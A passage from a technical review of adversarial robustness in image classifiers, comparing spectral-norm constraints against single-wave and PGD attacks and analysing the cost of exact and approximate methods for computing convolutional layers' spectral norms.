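Low-pass filtering has a similar effect. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, a CIFAR-10 network trained on images without high frequencies became more robust to high-frequency perturbations. According to the 2021 paper, this protection would be useless against an attack that uses a broader range of frequencies. Kanai and colleagues suggest that attacks on networks with SNC or Absum might be easier to notice, because people see coarse patterns more easily than fine ones, but they did not test this on viewers.

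### Attacks other than single waves

PGD also tests whether resistance to waves carries over to perturbations of other shapes. Kanai and colleagues used it both as a white-box attack and as a transferred one. For the transferred attack, they computed the perturbations on a substitute network, trained in the same way as the target but from different random starting weights. The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracies under these attacks, in per cent, with those under the worst wave.

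| Attack on CIFAR-10 | SNC | Absum | Weight decay | No regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst wave, 10/255 | 73.99 | 53.90 | 11.44 | 11.74 |
| Transferred PGD, 4/255 | 48.85 | 26.29 | 18.48 | 15.85 |
| White-box PGD, 4/255 | 13.39 | 0.26 | 8.42 | 0.17 |
| White-box PGD, 8/255 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 1.87 | 0.00 |
| White-box PGD, 8/255, after adversarial training | 48.74 | 49.39 | 49.38 | 48.77 |

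A perturbation of at most 4/255 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.87 on these images, compared with 1.54 for the wave. White-box PGD therefore reduces the accuracy of the network with SNC far more than the worst wave does, with a perturbation little more than half as long. At 8/255 the network loses almost all its accuracy, and the network with weight decay does slightly better. High accuracy under SFA is therefore not evidence of general robustness.

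SNC helps against the transferred attack on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it raises accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 from 16.68 to 36.57 per cent. Kanai and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks transfer between networks partly because the networks share a sensitivity to waves.

The SVHN results don't fit that explanation. At 4/255, the unregularised network had 54.39 per cent accuracy under the transferred attack, compared with 49.11 for Absum and 46.36 for SNC, even though Absum had raised accuracy under the worst wave by 15 points there. On the two grey datasets, SNC improved accuracy under the transferred attack at the two smaller perturbation sizes but slightly reduced it at the largest. Sensitivity to waves may contribute to transfer in some networks, but reducing it does not reliably weaken transferred attacks.

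Adversarial training is much more effective against PGD, and adding SNC to it brought no benefit on CIFAR-10. With the chosen threshold of 10, the networks with and without SNC were within 0.2 points of each other at all five attack strengths, so the cap may never have taken effect. Kanai and colleagues also applied a small weight decay to all parameters of both networks to prevent overfitting.

On the greyscale datasets, adversarially trained networks with SNC did clearly worse than those without it. Under PGD with a limit of 0.3, the combination scored 76.92 per cent on MNIST, compared with 84.86 for adversarial training alone. On Fashion-MNIST, the scores were 44.04 and 60.26. On CIFAR-100, the combination scored 26.61 per cent at 8/255, but Kanai and colleagues print two different figures for adversarial training alone, 26.24 and 25.42. The gain is too small to mean much when the two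 baseline figures differ by nearly a point.

These results cover only one way of combining the two methods. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) instead trains a wide residual network adversarially while penalising layers with large Lipschitz constants. The penalty includes a bound for batch normalisation, which Kanai and colleagues left unconstrained.

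They also did not run SFA against their adversarially trained networks. Yin and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes a CIFAR-10 network much more robust to high-frequency waves, so it was the natural defence to compare with SNC. The experiment shows that SNC beats weight decay and L1 regularisation against waves on CIFAR, but not whether it beats adversarial training, the standard defence.

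### Later tests of constrained networks

No published replication of the experiment has turned up, and nobody appears to have tested a newer norm-constrained network against single waves. The evidence that SNC protects against SFA therefore comes from one set of training runs, using images of at most 32 × 32 pixels and architectures that were already several years old in 2020.

Later work on constrained networks has used other attacks. Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, trained VGG16 on German traffic signs with a penalty on each layer's spectral norm. Against the one-step fast gradient sign method, an existing version of the penalty raised accuracy from 61.04 to 88.25 per cent, and their faster approximation raised it to 92.92. The two penalties also raised accuracy on clean images, from 83.45 per cent to 91.72 and 95.46 respectively,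 so part of the gain comes from better classification in general. A one-step attack is also a much weaker test than PGD.

*Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) covers networks whose convolutions have singular values that all equal 1. Such a layer amplifies no wave more than any other, which would make these networks an interesting target for SFA, but the tests used certificates and PGD instead. They also relied on an earlier finding that normalising the input improves accuracy under PGD, even though it raises the Lipschitz bound and so weakens the certificate.

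*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) proposes a defence that combines convolutions of norm at most 1 with random noise inside the network. Its main experiments measure certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack and a refined form of PGD. Part of the network filters out high frequencies, on the assumption that attackers hide perturbations there. A low-frequency wave would pass through that filter, and Kanai and colleagues' results suggest that a network with capped norms is most likely to be weak against low frequencies.

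*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) bounds a function's Lipschitz constant by adding up contributions from different frequencies. These frequencies describe how the function's output oscillates as its whole input changes. They are not the frequencies of waves in an image, so the bound does not predict which wave will fool a classifier.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines the Fourier heat map as perturbing each colour channel independently, so the map can include waves with opposite signs in, say, the red and green channels. SFA adds the same wave to all three channels, so Kanai and colleagues' worst case is the worst only among grey waves. A coloured wave of the same size might do more harm to a network with SNC, because a layer with a capped norm can still respond more strongly to differences between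 colours than to brightness. Testing this would need little more than a trained network and a set of labelled images.

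## Why the exact method's cost grows with input size and channel count

Clipping gave the best protection against single-frequency perturbations on the CIFAR datasets, but Kanai and colleagues doubt that it is practical. They clipped only once every 100 training steps because of the computation it required, and they warn that it can become infeasible for larger images. Sedghi and colleagues, however, found that clipping did not slow training much. Both groups give the same formula for the number of operations, so the disagreement must come from how that number compares with the rest of training and how fast the hardware performs those operations.

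### Counting the operations

The exact method starts by computing the Fourier transforms of the kernel's c² slices, each extended to n × n. The fast Fourier transform handles a row of n numbers in about n log n operations. In two dimensions it transforms all n rows and then all n columns, which takes about 2n² log n operations per slice and 2n²c² log n for the whole kernel.

Next come n² SVDs, one for each frequency response matrix P(u, v). The SVD of a c × c matrix takes a number of operations proportional to c³, so together they take about n²c³. Adding the two parts and ignoring constant factors gives

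O(n²c²(c + log n)).

The O means that the count grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor. On a 32 × 32 map with 64 channels, c + log n is 64 + 5 (with logarithms to base 2), so the SVDs account for most of the operations, and their larger constant factor increases that share.

Doubling the side length of the map quadruples the number of frequencies and therefore the work, with a slight further increase from the log n factor. Doubling the number of channels multiplies the work of each SVD by eight and that of the transforms by four. For the 32 × 32 map, going from 64 to 128 channels multiplies the total work by 7.7.

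The method extends every slice to n × n before transforming it, so the kernel's size k doesn't appear in the formula, and an 11 × 11 kernel takes as much computation as a 3 × 3 one. For a 1 × 1 kernel, P(u, v) is the same at every frequency, so one SVD is enough, and a program that uses this fact needs much less computation.

The brute-force alternative is to write out the layer's full matrix, which has n²c rows and columns, and compute its SVD. This takes O(n⁶c³) operations, n⁴ times as many as the SVDs in the Fourier method. That factor is about a million for a 32 × 32 map and 256 for a 4 × 4 map.

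In *LFA applied to CNNs*, van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025) timed the brute-force method on layers with 16 channels. It took 0.30 seconds for an 8 × 8 map, whose matrix has 1,024 rows, and over 400 seconds for a 32 × 32 map, whose matrix has 16,384. The largest matrix they could handle had 65,536 rows, the same number as for a 32 × 32 map with 64 channels. Beyond that size, memory soon became the limit.

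Running the layer takes far less computation than either method. The layer produces n²c output values for each image, each a sum of k²c products, so one image takes n²c²k² multiplications. The Fourier method takes (c + log n)/k² times as many operations, a ratio well above 1 with 3 × 3 kernels and hundreds of channels. Senderovich and colleagues make this comparison when they call the exact method too demanding.

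### The four stages of a ResNet-18

The version of ResNet-18 commonly trained on CIFAR has four stages. From each stage to the next, the side length n of the feature map halves and the number of channels c doubles. n²c² therefore stays at about 4.2 million, and every 3 × 3 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels takes the same 38 million multiplications per image. The exact method's operation count still rises with each stage because it has an extra factor of c.

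| Feature map | Exact method (billions of operations) | Brute force (billions) | Exact method relative to convolving one image | Relative to convolving 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 × 64 | 0.29 | 281,000 | 7.7 | 0.06 |
| 16 × 16 × 128 | 0.55 | 35,000 | 15 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 8 × 256 | 1.09 | 4,400 | 29 | 0.22 |
| 4 × 4 × 512 | 2.16 | 550 | 57 | 0.45 |

These counts leave out all constant factors. By these counts, clipping takes the most computation in the deepest layers, which have the smallest maps. A 4 × 4 map has only 16 frequencies, but each requires the SVD of a 512 × 512 matrix.

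The network has 13 such layers, four in the first stage and three in each of the others, and their counts add up to about 12.5 billion. A few other layers, which change the number of channels, would add somewhat to this total. The two-layer network that Kanai and colleagues trained on MNIST has at most 20 channels, and its count is less than a million. They found that clipping took about as long as the other regularisation methods on that network.

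### Memory

The transformed kernel has n²c² complex numbers. NumPy, which Kanai and colleagues used for this step, takes 16 bytes for each, so one layer of the ResNet-18 needs 67 MB. In the first stage, the original kernel takes about 0.15 MB in the usual single precision. Clipping also requires the singular vectors, which fill two more arrays the size of the transformed kernel and bring the total to about 200 MB. This is manageable because a program can process one layer at a time.

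If the same network receives images 256 pixels wide, every feature map has 64 times as many positions as with 32-pixel images, and each layer's transformed kernel takes 4.3 GB, not counting the singular vectors. At 512 pixels it takes 17 GB, and at 1,024 pixels 69 GB. Kanai and colleagues could not time SNC on images wider than 256 pixels. They attribute this to computational cost, but the memory requirement alone could have prevented it.

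Storing only one frequency from each mirrored pair would nearly halve these figures, and single precision would halve them again. Networks designed for large photographs also shrink the image early. The usual ResNet-18 for ImageNet reduces a 224 × 224 picture to a 56 × 56 map before its first residual block. At that point n²c² is 12.8 million, about three times the value for the CIFAR version, although the picture has 49 times as many pixels. The 4.3 GB figure would apply to a network that keeps the full resolution in its first stage, as the CIFAR version does.

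For volumetric data such as medical scans, the map has n³ positions instead of n², which Senderovich and colleagues note makes the storage problem worse. A 32 × 32 × 32 map with 64 channels would need 2.1 GB per layer.

### Cost relative to the rest of training

The warning that SNC becomes infeasible for larger inputs refers to its total computation time. Convolution time also scales with n², so training on larger images is slower with or without a cap. SNC's relative overhead is its computation time divided by training time.

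A training step passes a batch of B images through the network, but the kernel is the same for all of them, so a clip costs the same whatever the batch size. For one layer, the cost of a clip divided by the cost of convolving the batch is about

(c + log n)/(k²B).

The factor n² cancels, so with a fixed batch size, a larger image increases the computation needed for clipping, relative to training, only through the small log n term.

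That condition may fail for larger images, because the memory a training step needs for its feature maps grows with n²B. Going from 32-pixel to 256-pixel images may force a cut in batch size from 128 to 2, and each SNC clip would then take 64 times as much computation relative to a training step.

Clipping the 13 layers of the ResNet-18 once takes about a fifth as many operations as the forward pass on a batch of 128. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a clip adds about 7 per cent to the operations in a training step. Clipping every 100 steps reduces this to 0.07 per cent on average.

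Those figures are too optimistic because they are based on an SVD taking c³ operations. A full decomposition with singular vectors takes many times that, and multiplying complex numbers takes about four times as many operations as multiplying real ones. If the SVD takes 50c³ operations, a clip takes as much computation as three or four training steps, and one clip every 100 steps adds 3 or 4 per cent to the training time.

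Infrequent clipping works because the weights change slowly, and it may not reduce accuracy. Sedghi and colleagues' best accuracy was slightly lower when they clipped at every step than when they clipped every 100 steps.

### Measured growth with input size

van Betteray and colleagues also timed the Fourier method on layers with 16 channels, using 16 processor cores and no GPU. They tested maps up to 16,384 positions wide, far larger than those in ordinary image classifiers. The times are in seconds.

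| Side of the map | Fourier transforms | SVDs | Total | Growth from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.9 | 33.1 | 38.0 | |
| 2,048 | 18.2 | 131.8 | 150.0 | 3.9 |
| 4,096 | 69.1 | 527.3 | 596.4 | 4.0 |
| 8,192 | 318.0 | 2,217.3 | 2,535.3 | 4.3 |
| 16,384 | 1,966.9 | 8,898.1 | 10,865.0 | 4.3 |

The total time roughly quadruples with each doubling of the side length, as the formula predicts. The SVD has a larger constant factor than the transforms. At a side of 1,024, log n is 10 and c is 16, so the transforms would take 38 per cent of the time if the constant factors were equal, but they took 13 per cent. Their share should be even smaller in a layer with hundreds of channels and a much smaller map.

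The order in which a computer stores the numbers in memory also affects the speed. For the largest map, van Betteray and colleagues measured 8,898 seconds for the SVDs after an ordinary Fourier transform, but 5,927 seconds after their own version of the transform, which leaves the matrices in a more convenient order. The number and size of the matrices were the same both times.

Comparing layers within one network is a way to check the dependence on channels. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, timed an adapted form of the exact method on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They computed only the largest singular value at each frequency, using a faster iterative algorithm, so the operation count should be proportional to n²c² and stay the same in all four stages. For layers with equal numbers of input and output channels, the time rose from about 9 seconds in the first stage to about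 16 in the last, while the number of channels grew eightfold. Removing the full SVD therefore removed most of the dependence on c. The times are still long for a GPU, totalling 159 seconds for the 17 layers listed.

### Why the published timings disagree

Kanai and colleagues report that training ResNet-18 on 32 × 32 images for one epoch (one pass through the training set) took about ten times as long with SNC as with Absum. Absum adds little work, so training with it takes about as long as ordinary training. SNC clips once every 100 steps, so each clip took about as long as 900 ordinary steps.

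Singla and Feizi timed the clipping method on a GPU, using 10,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels. An epoch took 49.58 seconds without clipping and 156.46 seconds with it, an increase of 216 per cent. If they clipped once every 100 steps, as their description of the method suggests, each clip took as long as 216 ordinary steps.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one clip, in ordinary training steps |
|---|---|
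| Operation count, ResNet-18 on CIFAR, batch of 128 | 0.07 |
| The same count with 50c³ operations per SVD | 3 to 4 |
| Singla and Feizi, images of 224 × 224 pixels | 216 |
| Kanai and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR | about 900 |

The second and fourth rows are for the same network and the same batch size, since Kanai and colleagues used batches of 128. Comparing them shows that the measured cost is more than 200 times the cost estimated from the operation count. The gap between the last two rows is hard to interpret because they come from different networks and image sizes.

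Much of this gap probably comes from the implementation. Kanai and colleagues trained the network on an Nvidia V100 GPU but computed the Fourier transforms and SVDs with NumPy, which runs on the CPU. They say this part was difficult to parallelise. The GPU would then have been idle during every clip while the much slower CPU did the work.

The timings by van Betteray and colleagues allow a rough check. For a map 256 positions wide with 16 channels, the Fourier method took 2.51 seconds on an ordinary processor, or about 0.16 billion of the operations counted here per second. At that rate, one clip of the ResNet-18's 13 layers would take 78 seconds. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps, so a clip that takes as long as 900 steps lasts 2.3 ordinary epochs. The two results agree if an ordinary epoch took about 34 seconds, which is believable for this network on a V100. The check is only approximate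 because the processors differed, clipping also needs the singular vectors, and larger matrices use a processor more efficiently.

Sedghi and colleagues ran their method on a GPU. When they clipped at every step, 10,000 batches of CIFAR-10 took 11,004 seconds, or 1.1 seconds per batch for training and clipping together. They give no time for training without clipping, so the exact overhead is unknown, but a clip took at most 1.1 seconds on average. Clipping once every 100 steps therefore adds at most 0.011 seconds per step on average, which fits their remark that clipping did not slow training very much.

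Part of the difference from Kanai and colleagues must come from the networks. Sedghi and colleagues trained a network with 2.4 million weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18, and SVDs take much less computation when there are fewer channels. Nobody appears to have clipped the same network both on a GPU and with NumPy, so the effect of the implementation can only be inferred.

Clipping the kernel reshaped into an ordinary matrix takes about c³k² operations, while the exact method takes c³n². For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 map, that is over 100 times fewer. Yet in a test by Sedghi and colleagues, 10,000 batches took 14,490 seconds with the reshaped kernel, about a third longer than with the exact method. They suggest this may be because a GPU can work on many frequencies at once, whereas the reshaped kernel is a single larger matrix. With enough processors, the exact method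 could finish in O(n² log n + c³) time, because all the SVDs would run in parallel.

Their tests on random kernels support this. NumPy was faster for small kernels and maps, but the GPU version was much faster for larger ones. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) likewise attributes its method's speed to how efficiently GPUs process a batch of n² small matrices. But that method multiplies matrices instead of decomposing them, and multiplication is easier to parallelise than an SVD. The figures from Singla and Feizi suggest that moving the exact method to a GPU is not enough to make it fast on large images.

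### Computing more than the cap requires

The exact method computes every singular value of a layer, including the many below the cap. Sedghi and colleagues write that the projection needs the whole spectrum, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues object that it needs only the singular values above the cap and their singular vectors.

How much work this could save depends on the cap. If only a few singular values exceed it, finding just those should take much less computation than decomposing every P(u, v). But Sedghi and colleagues computed the singular values of an official ResNet trained on ImageNet, and most of the layers they plotted had at least 10,000 that were 1 or more. With a cap of 1, a method that lowers one singular value at a time would have to lower thousands in each of those layers before the whole network met the cap.

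## Faster ways to compute the spectral norm

Enforcing the cap by division requires only a layer's largest singular value, σ, so a program can skip most of what the exact method computes. Of that method's n²c²(c + log n) operations, n²c³ are for the SVDs and n²c² log n are for the Fourier transforms. Power iteration avoids both. Gram iteration replaces the SVDs with matrix multiplications, and local Fourier analysis replaces the fast Fourier transforms with short sums. Factored kernels keep the exact method but leave less to decompose.

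### Power iteration through the layer

Power iteration starts from a random input v of length 1. Each step applies the layer to v, applies the layer's transpose to the result, and rescales to length 1 to get the new v. The transpose sends each output value back to the inputs that contributed to it, with the same weights. Deep-learning libraries already include this operation because training uses it to pass gradients backwards. One step multiplies the part of v along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the most amplified direction comes to dominate. The estimate of σ is the length of the layer's output for the current v.

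Virmaux and Scaman, Gouk and colleagues, and Ryu and colleagues all used this method on neural networks in 2018 and 2019. It works with any padding and stride because it only runs the layer forwards and backwards. With circular padding, v usually converges to the wave that the layer amplifies most, so the method also finds the frequency at which the layer is most vulnerable.

The estimate never exceeds σ, because no input of length 1 can produce an output longer than σ. Take the two-pixel matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), whose norm is 3. Starting from (1, 0), the successive estimates are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998. If the estimate is too low, the norm stays above the cap. Dividing this matrix by 2.236, for example, leaves it with a norm of 1.34 instead of 1. Singla and Feizi list the version by Ryu and colleagues as giving a guaranteed bound, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of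 infinitely many steps.

Power iteration converges slowly when the largest singular values are close together. With values of 3 and 1, each step shrinks the unwanted part of v ninefold. With 3 and 2.9, a tenfold reduction takes about 34 steps. The estimate of σ is less affected than v, since any mixture of those two directions has a stretch of at least 2.9. Pan and Mishra warn that power iteration may fail to converge without a strictly largest singular value, but the estimate of σ still converges when the largest values are tied, because every mixture of the tied directions has a stretch of σ.

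The number of directions is a bigger obstacle to power iteration. A 32 × 32 map with 64 channels has 65,536 directions, so a random v typically has only about 1/256 of its length along any one of them. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, tested the method on random 3 × 3 kernels with up to 32 channels, where the full matrix was small enough to compute the true norm. After 100 steps, power iteration still underestimated it. A year earlier, *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* had used the estimate after 100 steps as its reference value for the norm.

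Each step of power iteration takes two convolutions, or 2n²c²k² multiplications. That is 75 million for each equal-channel layer of the CIFAR ResNet-18, regardless of stage. By the operation counts given earlier, the exact method takes as many operations as 4 steps in the first stage and 29 in the last, but those counts understate the work of the SVD, which has a large constant factor. In the ImageNet timings by Singla and Feizi, power iteration through the layer took about 5 seconds for all 17 layers, while computing the largest singular values by the Fourier route took 159 seconds. The power iteration time per layer rose from about 0.04 seconds in the first stage to 1.04 in the last, although the number of multiplications per step doesn't change. GPUs may handle small maps with many channels less efficiently.

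### Reusing the vector between training steps

The weights, and usually the direction they amplify most, change little from one training step to the next. A program can therefore store v and start from it at the next training step, where one or a few power steps are often enough. Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021) call this the warm-start power method in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization*, and warn that without it, training time grows almost in proportion to the number of power steps.

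That warning applies to very small batches. For each layer, a training step on B images takes about as much computation as 3B forward convolutions, and a power step takes about as much as two. Each power step therefore adds about 67 per cent to the convolution operations with one image per batch, but about 0.5 per cent with 128. With 128 images, ten steps from a random start would add about 5 per cent.

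The stored vector is as large as the layer's input. For a 32 × 32 map with 64 channels, it takes about 0.26 MB in single precision, far less than the 67 MB of the transformed kernel. Runkel and colleagues are more concerned about three-dimensional medical images, where these vectors can take several gigabytes and memory often limits the batch to one or two images.

The iteration usually stops when applying the layer and then its transpose to v gives nearly the same result as multiplying v by the square of the estimate. This shows that the estimate is close to some singular value of the layer, but not necessarily the largest.

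### Gram iteration

Gram iteration multiplies each frequency response matrix P(u, v) on the left by its conjugate transpose. The result is called a Gram matrix, and its singular values are the squares of the original ones. Repeating the operation squares them again, so the largest soon becomes much larger than the rest. After N rounds, the program takes the Frobenius norm of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared absolute entries) and then the 2ᴺ-th root of the norm. The largest result over all frequencies is the estimate of σ.

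Since the squared Frobenius norm is also the sum of the squared singular values, the estimate after N rounds, for a P(u, v) with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, is

(σ₁ᴹ + σ₂ᴹ + …)^(1/M), where M = 2ᴺ⁺¹.

The sum includes σ₁ᴹ and has no negative terms, so the estimate cannot fall below σ₁. It also cannot exceed σ₁ × c^(1/M), because the sum has at most c terms, none larger than σ₁ᴹ. With 64 channels, the estimate after six rounds is at most 3.3 per cent too high, whatever the weights.

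The two-channel layer worked out by hand earlier is a convenient test. At frequency 0, its matrix has rows (2, 2) and (2, 0) and a norm of 1 + √5, or 3.23607. One round gives the matrix with rows (8, 4) and (4, 4), and the next gives the matrix with rows (80, 48) and (48, 32). The table compares the estimates with those of power iteration on the same matrix, starting from (1, 0).

| Rounds or steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
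|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.82843 | 3.46410 |
| 1 | 3.22490 | 3.25315 |
| 2 | 3.23583 | 3.23625 |
| 3 | 3.23606 | 3.23607 |

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above and power iteration from below. They look equally fast here because the singular values, 3.24 and 1.24, are far apart. With values of 3 and 2.9, six rounds of Gram iteration overestimate the norm by 0.01 per cent, while six steps of power iteration, starting from an equal mixture of the two singular directions, underestimate it by 1 per cent.

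Gram iteration is fast because it squares a matrix repeatedly. Each step of power iteration applies the first Gram matrix once, whereas six rounds of Gram iteration multiply together 32 copies of it, and 12 rounds multiply together 2,048. This fits the convergence test in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, where Gram iteration reached the norm to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds and power iteration had not converged after 2,000 steps.

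Squaring also makes the numbers grow fast. A singular value of 3.24 becomes about 10⁶⁵ after seven rounds, which is too large for single precision. The program therefore divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm before every round, keeps a running logarithm of the factors it has removed, and restores them at the end. Without that last step, the result would not be an upper bound.

Delattre and colleagues claim that convergence is always quadratic, meaning that the error after each round is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error. The 2 × 2 identity matrix is a counterexample. Its singular values are both 1, and the estimates are 1.414, 1.189, 1.091 and 1.044, so the error only about halves each round. Their proof adds two terms that should cancel. Convergence is much faster when one singular value is strictly the largest, but clipping creates ties or near-ties at the threshold,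 so the slower rate matters for capped layers. The limit of 3.3 per cent after six rounds holds in either case.

Each round of Gram iteration multiplies c × c matrices at n² frequencies, which takes about n²c³ operations, the same order as the SVDs. The method also still needs memory for the transformed kernel. It is faster on a GPU because GPUs multiply matrices faster than they decompose them. According to Delattre and colleagues, it produces the same norms as the exact method for circular padding in much less time.

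They also propose reducing the n² factor by computing the matrices on a coarser frequency grid and multiplying the result by a correction. The published correction can be too small. For example, the single-channel kernel with rows (4, −2, 4), (−2, 1, −2) and (4, −2, 4) stretches every wave by 9 on a 3 × 3 grid, and the correction raises this to a supposed upper bound of 15.6 for larger maps. But on any map with an even side, the kernel stretches a one-pixel checkerboard by 25. The proof omits a factor of 2 from the theorem it adapts, so the coarse grid needs twice as many points per side for the same correction to hold.

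Penalizing σ during training, instead of dividing the weights by it, requires the gradient of σ with respect to the weights. Singla and Feizi point out that, with power iteration, differentiating with respect to the layer's full matrix gives nonzero gradients to entries that must stay zero, and different gradients to entries that share a weight. Gram iteration works from the kernel, and its estimate has an explicit gradient formula that accounts for every iteration.

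### Local Fourier analysis

Van Betteray and colleagues borrow local Fourier analysis from the numerical solution of differential equations. They compute every P(u, v) directly, without extending each kernel slice to n × n and transforming it. They multiply the c × c matrix of weights at each of the k² kernel positions by the value of the wave there, then add the results. The hand calculation for the two-channel layer did the same with two positions.

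This replaces the log n term with n²c²k². If the kernel size is fixed, the total is O(n²c³), the time the SVDs take. But k² is 9 for a 3 × 3 kernel, while log n is only 5 on a 32 × 32 map, so the formula alone doesn't show that the method is faster at ordinary sizes.

Computing the frequency matrices faster saves little time overall. With 16 channels and a map 1,024 positions wide, this step took 1.3 seconds instead of 4.9, but the SVDs still took 31.7 seconds, so the total fell only from 38.0 to 33.0 seconds. At a width of 256, the total fell from 2.51 to 2.30 seconds. The largest speed-up, at a width of 16,384, was a factor of 1.44. The ordinary Fourier transform was faster on maps 4 and 8 positions wide, the sizes in the last two stages of a CIFAR ResNet-18. More channels would shrink the gain further.

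Local Fourier analysis could save more memory. Each frequency matrix depends only on the kernel, so a program that needs only σ can build one matrix, find its largest singular value and discard the matrix before building the next. It would then hold c² numbers instead of n²c². Combining this approach with Gram iteration would also remove the SVDs.

### Factored kernels

Senderovich and colleagues reduce the number of channels in the SVD computation. They restrict the kernel to a tensor-train form, which splits the layer into three convolutions with no activation function between them. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces c channels to r, a k × k convolution acts on those r channels, and another 1 × 1 convolution expands them back to c.

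If the two outer convolutions are orthogonal, the nonzero singular values of the whole layer are those of the middle one. This is because the final convolution preserves the length of its input, while the initial one preserves the part of its input that lies in r combinations of channels and removes the rest. Any tensor-train kernel can be put in this form by using the QR decomposition to move the non-orthogonal parts of the outer matrices into the middle kernel. The exact method then takes O(n²r²(r + log n)) time, and needs memory proportional to r² instead of c².

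In the wide residual network, whose widest layers have 640 channels, a rank r of 192 should reduce the SVD work in those layers about 37-fold. The measured time to clip the whole network fell only 4.1-fold, to about a minute and a half, partly because the reduction is smaller in narrower layers. Clipping this way is still far slower than dividing by a power-iteration estimate.

The restriction had little effect on accuracy in this network. With clipping at 2 and a rank of 256, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.73 per cent on clean images and 55.83 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 95.99 and 55.77 per cent for the full kernel. The convolutional layers also had 2.4 times fewer weights. In another architecture, Senderovich and colleagues used a training penalty to keep the outer matrices nearly orthogonal. Weakening the penalty could improve the results but let the network's Lipschitz constant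 rise above 1, so the equality of singular values depends on how strictly orthogonality is enforced.

Depthwise separable layers restrict the kernel further. A depthwise convolution applies one k × k filter to each channel separately, and a 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels. With 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters, the two convolutions have 4,672 weights in total, compared with 36,864 for a standard convolution.

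Runkel and colleagues compute the spectral norms of the depthwise and mixing steps separately. The depthwise norm is the largest magnitude in the Fourier transforms of the c filters, which takes about n²c log n operations and no SVD. The mixing step applies the same c × c matrix at every position, so power iteration on that matrix takes about c² operations per step and stores only c numbers. The product of the two norms is an upper bound on the norm of the combined steps, provided that the power iteration has converged.

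For zero padding, they extend the filters to the size of the padded image, which gives an upper bound on the depthwise norm. In a trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, the bound exceeded the estimated norm by an average of 2.8 per cent for layers with stride 1 and 75.6 per cent for layers with stride 2. They estimated the norms with 30 steps of power iteration, which can only underestimate them, so the bound may be slightly tighter than these figures suggest.

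Controlling the norms lengthened a training epoch of MobileNetV2 on ImageNet by 2 per cent, from 3,016 to 3,074 seconds. It lengthened an epoch of a depthwise separable ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 by 63 per cent, from 36.6 to 59.6 seconds, and the final fully connected layer accounted for a considerable part of the added time.

However, those networks needed loose caps. Without batch normalisation, the CIFAR-10 network reached 90.7 per cent accuracy with a cap of 5 on each layer, but no more than 16.6 per cent with a cap of 1. A cap of 5 on 33 layers gives no useful guarantee for the whole network. Runkel and colleagues also did not test any of the networks against attacks.

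### Fourier transforms across channels

Pan and Mishra (2021) claim that their method avoids both the SVDs over channels and the dependence on n. It approximates each k × k filter by the product of a column and a row, which is exact for some filters, such as the Sobel edge detector. It then applies a Fourier transform to the separated weights, keeps only the entry with the largest magnitude, transforms back, and takes the largest entry of the result as the norm.

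Separating the kernel also introduces an error, though sometimes a small one. For example, the 3 × 3 edge-detection kernel described earlier has a norm of 8, and its best column-times-row approximation has a norm of 8.49.

The Fourier step relies on the theorem that a single-channel convolution's singular values are the magnitudes of its kernel's Fourier transform. Pan and Mishra apply the transform to matrices whose rows are output channels and whose columns combine input channels with kernel positions, which treats channels like positions in the image. But a layer's weights don't repeat from channel to channel as they do from position to position, so the theorem doesn't apply.

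A 1 × 1 layer that copies each of 64 channels unchanged shows how large the error can be. Its weights form the 64 × 64 identity matrix, so its norm is 1. The largest magnitude in the two-dimensional Fourier transform of that matrix is 64, which is 64 times too large. Transforming that value back with the usual scaling gives 1/64, which is 64 times too small.

Their cost formula, which is about c²k log(c²k) when the numbers of input and output channels are equal, doesn't contain n either. This implies that they don't extend the kernel to the size of the map, although the theorem requires it. Without this extension, the transform can underestimate the norm. For example, the one-dimensional filter (−2, 1, −2) has a magnitude of 3 at all three frequencies of its unextended transform, but it stretches an alternating signal by a factor of 5.

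Pan and Mishra's method did make training faster than the earlier power-iteration penalty. An epoch of VGG16 took 14.5 seconds without a penalty, 29.1 with the power-iteration penalty and 18.1 with theirs. They describe this as a 60.5 per cent reduction in time, but the time fell by 38 per cent, and 60.5 per cent is the increase in speed. Their penalty may still be a useful regulariser, since it discourages certain large combinations of weights. However, the accuracy gains they report under attack are not evidence that it estimates σ well, and it can't be used to certify that a layer meets a cap.

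### Comparison of the methods

In the table, "per step" and "per round" mark computation that repeats until the estimate is good enough, and r is the reduced number of channels in a tensor-train layer. The kernel size is fixed.

| Method | Dependence on input size | Dependence on channels | Side of error | Padding covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Fourier method | n² log n | c³ | None | Circular |
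| Power iteration through the layer | n² per step | c² per step | Below | Any |
| Gram iteration on P(u, v) | n² per round, plus n² log n once | c³ per round | Above | Circular; zero padding needs a separate version or a correction |
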